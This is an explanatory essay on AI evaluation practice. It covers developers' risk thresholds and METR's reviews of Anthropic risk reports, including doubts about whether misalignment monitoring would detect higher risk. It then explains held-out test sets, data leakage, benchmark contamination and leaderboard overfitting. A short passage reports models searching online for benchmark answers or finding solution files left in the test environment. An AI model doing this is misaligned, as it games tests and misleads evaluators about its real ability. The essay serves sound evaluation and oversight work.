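One response to an inconclusive result is to adopt the safeguards anyway. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against weapons misuse. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

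The other response is to rely on judgement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, citing as part of its evidence a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded in its review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

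A small survey is weak evidence even if everyone answers it well. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model could not replace a researcher, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who think it could is still 18%. A larger survey would measure opinion more precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong, because colleagues who work with the same tools and read the same internal messages can all make the same mistake.

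METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the August report, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk but with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again supported the overall rating for the models of mid-July but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

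A disputed figure in the same report shows what can happen without an "inconclusive" category. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had a reason to lean lower, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, an estimate just under 2 with that much uncertainty cannot support a plain "not yet", for the same reason that 79% agreement cannot get the model past the regulator's margin.

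Outsiders cannot easily check which reading is right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

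### METR's October review

METR had published a separate review in October about misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change any conclusions.

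The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

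So those who agree that the risk is "low" still disagree about the evidence for it. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion has to be checked again with each more capable model, and models are beginning to pass the tests used for that check. If the method would not detect a higher risk, a future "low" rating from it would not reassure anyone who had read the review.

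### Fixed thresholds and changing threats

Developers change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new versions of the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Version 3 of the policy brought a more basic change. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its competitors did. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces their exchange.

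The argument for fixed thresholds is that developers are under pressure to release a model by the time they have test results. They have spent heavily on it and may have announced a release date. Their staff can always find some flaw in the wording of the old threshold, and they may be right. Outsiders can't tell a sound correction from a convenient one, because both are proposed after the results are in and come with similar explanations.

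One objection to fixed thresholds is that they can guard against the wrong thing. In its criticism of the February report, METR said that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before that point, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. A company that stuck to a threshold of full automation would have had no reason to react if its research speed doubled. Thresholds can also become too strict over time. METR's template compares models with the frontier of early 2024, and a developer that still used that comparison today would spend its effort examining models that nobody has reason to fear.

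Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for fixed standards. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants the field to prioritize publishing much more of the underlying evidence, so that outside scientists can interpret it and shared standards can follow. This is persuasive about what auditors can certify now. But companies still have to decide whether to release models in the meantime, and a developer that publishes evidence after a release can still decide beforehand how much risk is too much.

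A developer can avoid much of the conflict by separating the harm it wants to prevent from the test it uses to detect that harm. It can keep the statement of the harm for years and replace the test whenever models become too capable for it. In METR's template, a committee has to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publishes the change with a record of earlier versions. Two weeks is not long when a release is near. A stronger rule would apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing has not yet begun, and would have the developer report each model's result under both the old and new thresholds for a while. Readers could then see when a model passed only because the threshold had changed, and judge the reasons for the change with that in mind.

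## Building a held-out set and keeping it unseen

The regulator's thresholds apply to every report the model would sort, so the held-out set needs to represent those reports. The regulator first defines the population of cases. Staff sort everything that arrives, including scanned letters, reports in other languages and forms with half the fields empty. If the model will receive these too, they belong in the population, because leaving out the awkward ones would make the test easier than the job. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study of autism prediction that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated the model's accuracy.

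Suppose 40,000 reports arrive each year, 30,000 from health professionals and 10,000 from patients. In a simple random sample, every report has the same chance of selection, so about a quarter would come from patients. If the regulator also wants a precise figure for patients' reports, it can sample each group (a stratum) separately and weight each group's result by its share of all reports. If it samples 500 reports from each group, and the model agrees with the panel on 88% of the professionals' reports and 80% of the patients', the estimate for all reports is 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 80, or 86%. An unweighted average would give 84%, because patients sent half of the sample but only a quarter of all reports.

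The regulator stratifies the sample by sender only. Oversampling reports that staff marked urgent would add urgent cases to the test, but it would leave fewer of the urgent reports that staff missed, which are the ones the regulator most hopes the model will catch. If half of a 1,000-report sample came from reports staff marked urgent and half from those they marked routine, the panel would judge about 310 to be urgent, compared with 200 in a random sample. Only about 41 of the 310 would be ones staff had missed, compared with 60 of the 200.

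Next, the regulator should remove duplicates before it splits the reports. A doctor and a patient may report the same reaction, and the manufacturer may forward a third copy. Software can find identical texts and long shared passages, and a clerk can check reports that match on drug, date and the patient's age. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test reports have near-copies among the examples in the model's instructions, and the model gets all 100 right. If it agrees with the panel on only 80% of the other 900, it would score 82% overall and seem to match the staff.

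The regulator uses the 500 reports from its baseline study as the development set, because its managers have already studied the errors in them. It draws the held-out set from reports that arrived after the supplier finished training this version of the model, but before staff learned that a model might replace them. Each report already has a first label from staff, so the same reports can measure both the staff and the model. All reports about one patient go into the same set. Splitting by date may miss seasonal events, such as the reactions that follow autumn flu vaccinations, because the window covers only six months.

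The regulator then has someone outside the project draw the sample, store the reports separately from the panel's labels, and log every access. That person also records a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The project team gets no access until it has fixed the model version, the instructions and the scoring code.

### How splits fail

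Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches a model and inflates its measured performance. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews of research using machine learning in 17 scientific fields. All 22 had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't give an overall error rate, because the researchers searched for reviews that reported problems. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the 294 as a lower bound, since most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. The problem is common in some fields, such as law, where one review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers.

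Some errors are elementary, such as having no separate test set, but others are easy to miss. In one study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, researchers split the data by image rather than by patient, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. Preparing the data before splitting it can also cause leakage. For example, if researchers fill in missing values with averages from the whole dataset, the training data will contain information from the test cases.

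Leakage can change a field's conclusions. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better. The two researchers could not have caught any of these errors by reading the papers alone. Similarly, the regulator cannot check a supplier's split from a sales document that promises "testing on unseen data".

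Related items can sometimes be on both sides of a split. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about cases with the same dependence. The regulator will keep receiving reports about drugs it already knows, so the same drug can fairly appear in both sets. If it wanted to know how the model would handle newly approved drugs, it would have to choose some drugs and keep every report about them out of the development set.

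### What the development set is for

The team can use the 500 development reports however it likes. It can read them, compare sets of instructions, fix the code, check the scoring and find out whether the model is running properly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones.

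Elicitation also belongs here, and it can raise scores substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in open-source software. On a smaller version of it, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold (the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions) and 28.3% with the best one.

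Tuning on the final test items would inflate the score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five items for manual experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

These shares would suit the regulator badly. If its panel had time to label only 1,000 reports, a 30% share would leave 300 for the final test. The confidence interval around a score of 86% would then extend about 4 points on each side, nearly the whole 5-point margin. The regulator should give most of the panel's time to the held-out set, because it can accept instructions slightly worse than the best available, but an inconclusive test would delay it by months.

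The team should record every setting it tries, including the ones it rejects. Reviewers can then judge whether the team tested the model fairly and gave a rival model the same attention.

### SWE-bench Verified

Test items published online may end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench was especially exposed because it took its tasks from 12 public software projects. For each task, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the project fixed it. The model passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's history.

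Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of them, with three people labelling each task, and filtered out 68.3% based on the labels. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score on these was 33.2%, about double its score on the full benchmark. OpenAI warned at the time that training data from the internet probably included some of the tasks. The benchmark still became a standard measure of coding ability, which companies regularly quoted when they launched models.

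OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

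That makes about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those fairly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The ceiling may be lower, since OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

The other defect was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

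The two defects reinforced each other. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", although its description did not. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model that had not seen the project's later history could have written a correct fix and still failed, so the task rewarded memory over programming skill.

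OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation five months later (Ganhotra, 2026), estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's public tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra objects that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

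Near-copies in training data can have a similar effect to exact copies. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap may instead be due to difficulty, because common types of problem appear more often in training data and may also be easier.

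### Answers that reach the model during the test

Even when an item was never in the training data, the model can find its answer during the test. The International Network gives examples of models that searched for benchmark answers online or found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can disable internet access, isolate the test computer, and use software to scan the transcripts for cheating.

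Disabling the internet also removes a tool that the model may have in real use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lets models search the web when it tests them on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the organisation considers this valid because the problems are unpublished and looking up papers is part of the work. But in a run described in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A mathematician would welcome such a shortcut, so this counts as a failure only if the test is meant to measure reasoning without it.

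Web access would cause a different problem for the medicines regulator. The regulator publishes safety warnings, so a model tested on an old report could find a warning issued months after that report arrived. The staff who first sorted the report didn't have that warning, and the model won't have later warnings when it sorts new reports.

The answer may even be in the input. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The regulator's archive contains similar clues. If staff telephone the sender only when they consider a report urgent, a call date in the record shows that they judged it urgent. The evaluators therefore have to reconstruct each report as it looked on arrival, before anyone added notes, codes or a case officer's name.

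### New items and their costs

The surest protection against contamination is to write new items. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) to find out how much models' performance depended on memorization. The benchmark GSM8k consisted of school mathematics problems that had been public since 2021, so the researchers had people write a new equivalent, GSM1k, without help from language models.

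A lower score on the new problems could have meant that those problems were harder, so the team compared the two sets. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two older language models, which could not have seen GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

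Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation, though the relationship was only moderate. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination had inflated the weaker models' scores, but they hadn't relied on memory alone. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new set and still solved more than half of it.

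Writing new items takes a lot of work. The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after the checks and the matching to GSM8k. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues also had to send every problem to the companies' servers. They believed that companies typically do not train on such data, but kept some spare problems hidden in case they were wrong.

The regulator faces the same risk. The version under test is already fixed, but if the supplier keeps logs of the held-out reports, they could end up in the training data for the next version. A contract can forbid this, though the regulator would struggle to detect a breach. Running the model on the regulator's own computers would be safer and also protect patients' privacy, but not every supplier allows it.

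Using recent items takes less work than writing new ones. OpenAI, concerned that exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have affected its results, tested GPT-6 Astra on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. This only works if the items appeared after the model's training ended, and the protection is temporary. Epoch AI, for example, tests models on open problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős, which at first had no known solutions that could leak. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems, and later models may learn those solutions in training.

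Evaluators who publish items can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. This takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers to filter their data, and it fails when someone copies a question without the string. OpenAI recommends password protection as well. Keeping the answers private offers more protection, although a developer with the questions can pay experts to answer them.

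### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI later acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI as the sponsor without the company's permission. When Epoch did name OpenAI, around the launch of the o3 model, it still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

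OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's model on them but needed written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch was still completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material in training. One commenter advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing.

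A developer can benefit from test items even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. If it has access to the items, it can score every draft of a model on them and keep the version that happens to do best, which competitors without access cannot do.

The held-out problems offer a way to check for an unfair advantage. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main part (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in the harder Tier 4, with their solutions.

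| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, as Epoch AI notes, and they point in opposite directions. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, showed a similar pattern in Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved across two runs were held out. So there is no sign that access inflated the Tier 4 scores. The evidence against inflation is weaker for Tiers 1–3. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, so access may have given a substantial advantage. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems, but not the solutions, whereas it had neither for the held-out problems in Tier 4.

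Secrecy also lowers quality, because fewer people can look for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch probably could not have built the benchmark without a sponsor, but it could have told the contributors about the arrangement from the start and withheld a larger share of the problems.

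### NIST as custodian

An independent custodian can hold the items so that neither the sponsor nor the developer sees them. NIST's July 2026 programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), works this way. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations submit an original dataset and a task. Developers volunteer their models. NIST tests them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with the developers' names.

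AITE opened with three tests on images. One has 641 trials and concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that confine single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variants in human genomes, and the third has 3,000 trials on whether models can recognise public safety emergencies. NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tests in its road map, but the programme started with results from a single model. For now, NIST is accepting very few new datasets and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add.

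Using a custodian therefore solves the problem of access, but it means waiting and giving up some control. The custodian also has to be competent, since outsiders can't inspect the items for errors. The medicines regulator could do this without a national programme by asking a statistician at another public body to hold the reports and run the final test, as long as the law allows it to share patients' data.

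In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting a model that has taken a blind test to get similar results on new data and tasks.

### Unseen patients at another hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how large the difference can be. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

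Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, lower than Epic had reported. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Differences between the patients may not explain the whole drop, because the study also used its own definition of when sepsis began. Michigan's doctors needed to know how well the model worked on their own patients under their own definition, and hiding Epic's test patients more carefully would not have shown them that.

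Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar failure in models that detect pneumonia on X-rays. Models trained on images from one hospital did not generalize to another because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. A held-out set from the first hospital could not have revealed this, even if it had been kept unseen.

The regulator should give little weight to a supplier's results on unseen reports from another country, because doctors there may use different forms and mean something different by "urgent". If the regulator later launches a phone app for patients, staff should sort the first few hundred app reports, send them to the panel, and test the model on them before the model sorts any app reports itself.

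## Why a held-out set loses value with repeated use

Hiding the reports is not enough if the supplier can keep asking for scores. Suppose the regulator's held-out set contains 640 reports and the custodian reveals only percentages. The supplier submits a version of the model and learns it scored 81%. It rewords the instructions, gets 83% and keeps the change. The next change lowers the score to 82%, so the supplier undoes it. After 20 rounds the supplier still hasn't seen the reports, but it has chosen its instructions partly because they happen to suit these 640 reports.

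A confidence interval assumes that the model is independent of the held-out items. *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this assumption fails once a team changes its model in response to a score. The score can then keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Unlike contamination, it can happen through the scores alone, without the held-out items ever reaching the model.

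Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses only scores to learn about a held-out set's labels. An entrant in a competition submits many lists of random labels, discards those that score below 50%, and takes the majority label for each item among the rest. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance on this particular set, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 640 side-effect reports to mark urgent or routine, 200 random lists would give a combined list that scores about 62%, but the entrant would still be guessing on any other reports.

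Analysts can get a similar result without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random measurements and a random label. The analyst picked measurements that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have done better than 50% on new cases.

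### Picking the best of 20 equal versions

Most teams overfit in a simpler way, by testing several versions and reporting the best score. If the supplier tests 20 versions on 640 reports, and each version's true rate of agreement with the panel is 82%, some will score higher by luck and some lower. The standard error of each score is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 640), or about 1.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 2.8 points above its true level.

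| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

Most of the excess comes from the first few versions. An excess of 2.8 points is more than half of the regulator's 5-point margin. If all 20 versions truly agreed with the panel on only 79% of reports, the best would score about 82% on average and seem to match the staff.

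These figures assume that the versions make independent errors, which is rarely true of versions of one model. A report so garbled that every version gets it wrong lowers all 20 scores equally, so it can't make one version look better than the rest. When errors are correlated, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the versions' errors. With a correlation of 0.75, the 2.8 points become 1.4.

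Blum and Hardt saw this kind of correlation in a machine-learning contest hosted by Kaggle. They repeatedly split the final test data at random and rescored the top 50 entries on each part. The scores mostly rose or fell together, which Blum and Hardt attributed to related classifiers failing on roughly the same items.

When the versions really differ, choosing the highest score is still a sensible way to find a good one. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as that of the chance error. The highest-scoring of 20 versions will then score about 4 points above the average version, and about 2 of those points will reflect a real difference. The supplier should keep that version but test it on new reports to find out how good it is.

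### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release fewer scores. A competition organiser chooses a step size and releases a new score only when an entry beats the participant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best score.

With a step of 2 points, the regulator's custodian might score a first version at 82.2% and report 82%, the nearest step. A second version scores 83.4%, too small an improvement, so the custodian reports 82% again. The supplier can't tell whether that version scored 83.4% or 60%. A third version scores 84.7%, and the custodian reports 84%. Starting from 82%, the supplier can receive at most eight new scores, however many versions it submits.

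The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the reported score stays close to the true performance of the best version submitted so far, however the participant uses the feedback. In the worst case, the error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make the error grow with the square root of k/n, which is much larger when k is large.

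Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size by comparing each entry with the previous best, item by item. They ran their attack on it using 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real entries from the Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method, but there had been little overfitting to correct.

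### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method allows the analyst to ask many more questions. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. The regulator could use its development set in place of the training data. For each version, the program works as follows:

1. It computes the version's score on the development set and on the held-out set.
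2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the development score. The analyst learns only that the held-out score is close to it.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it returns no more scores.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, which limits how much any single item can affect what the analyst learns. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for protecting people's records in databases. Until the budget runs out, every returned score is within a chosen distance of the true value, with a chosen probability. Versions that don't overfit use very little of the budget, so the analyst can test a very large number of them. The number of overfit versions the analyst can test can grow roughly with the square of the size of the held-out set.

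In the experiment with random labels, this method stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. When Dwork and colleagues added some measurements that did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### Why few evaluators use either

Both guarantees are weak for sets small enough for experts to label. With 640 items and 20 submissions, the cube root of log(k)/n is 0.17, or 17 points, before any constant factor. Halving the Ladder's error bound takes eight times as many items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to a little under six times by adding randomness, and showed that any further improvement would also require progress on a harder problem that researchers had been unable to solve for years. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when participants have several accounts, the number of items the Ladder needs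 grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The reusable holdout needs even more data. Checking 20 versions to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 4.5 million reports by the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof, even with a budget of one. The regulator receives 40,000 a year, and could get much the same assurance from 20 separate held-out sets of 640 reports, or 12,800 in all. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and chose looser ones for their experiment, but an evaluator who uses looser settings no longer has the proof's guarantee.

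Both methods also need a custodian who controls all access to the answers, so they cannot protect a benchmark that anyone can download. Neither method always gives developers the exact score they want to publish.

Hardt argued in 2015 that trying to limit what analysts do is "ill-fated" and that pre-registration is usually too restrictive for modern data analysis. That is fair for a team that improves its model every day, but the regulator has one decision to make, so it can score the model once.

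### What happened to heavily reused tests

The theory describes the worst case, and some tests have lost much less of their value. Researchers tuned image-recognition systems on ImageNet for nearly a decade. When Recht and colleagues built a new version of the test, scores fell but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same. If adaptive overfitting had caused most of the drop, the systems that had gained most from tuning should have lost the most and fallen in the ranking. All the systems could have overfitted by a similar amount, but the stable ranking fits better with Recht and colleagues' explanation that the two sets of photographs differed slightly.

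The way people use scores may partly protect a held-out set. Blum and Hardt note that analysts who only check whether a new version scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Correlated errors also help. Neither protects much against a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best result.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found developers doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site turns the votes into ratings, much like chess ratings. Some companies could test several private variants and make only one public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

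Picking the highest of several Chatbot Arena ratings selects for luck, because each rating contains chance error. This is true even though the questions are always new, which leaves no fixed test set to overfit. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped, so the gap between their ratings was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two ratings is exploiting that noise. If 27 equally good variants had ratings as uncertain as these, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

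Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the size depended on a variance Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in after release. The shrinkage is plausible because new votes on a single published model are a fresh test. But a company gets most of its publicity on launch day, before many of those votes exist. LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

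They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues, some of whom had submitted their own models to the site, believed only certain companies knew about private testing. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site could handle. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response had missed the main point, which is that companies have a reason to game the ranking if they can hide the scores of their rejected variants, even if every company has equal access to private testing.

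### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A test can also lose value when the best models all score about the same on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The paper's index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

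One study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, and concluded that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 were private. If private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, about one of those four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Saturation is also different from overfitting. If models have mastered a task, their scores on a private test will converge too, and those scores will be correct. The study is therefore weak evidence against keeping test items private, which is meant to prevent inflated scores. It does show that a private set may stop being useful for choosing between models even if nobody has misused it.

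Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as a benchmark grows.

### What rankings can still support

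Hardt, who helped to develop both remedies, has since written a book on why benchmarks worked as well as they did, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but absolute scores do not. Researchers tested this by building ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They retrained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

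Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. Developers trained the older image systems on the same data, but each language model has its own training data, and a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt's solution is to train every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing them. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leading ones.

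So the regulator could rely on a much-used public benchmark to choose which three of ten models to try, but not to compare a model with its own staff. Preferably, the benchmark would test a single task similar to the regulator's.

### Rules for the regulator's set

The regulator should allow one final scoring per decision. The project team compares versions on the 500 development reports and sends only the highest-scoring one to the custodian. The team should expect that version's score to fall on the held-out set, because the highest scorer among 20 equally good versions would score up to about 3 points too high on the development set. A drop of that size is no reason to choose another version.

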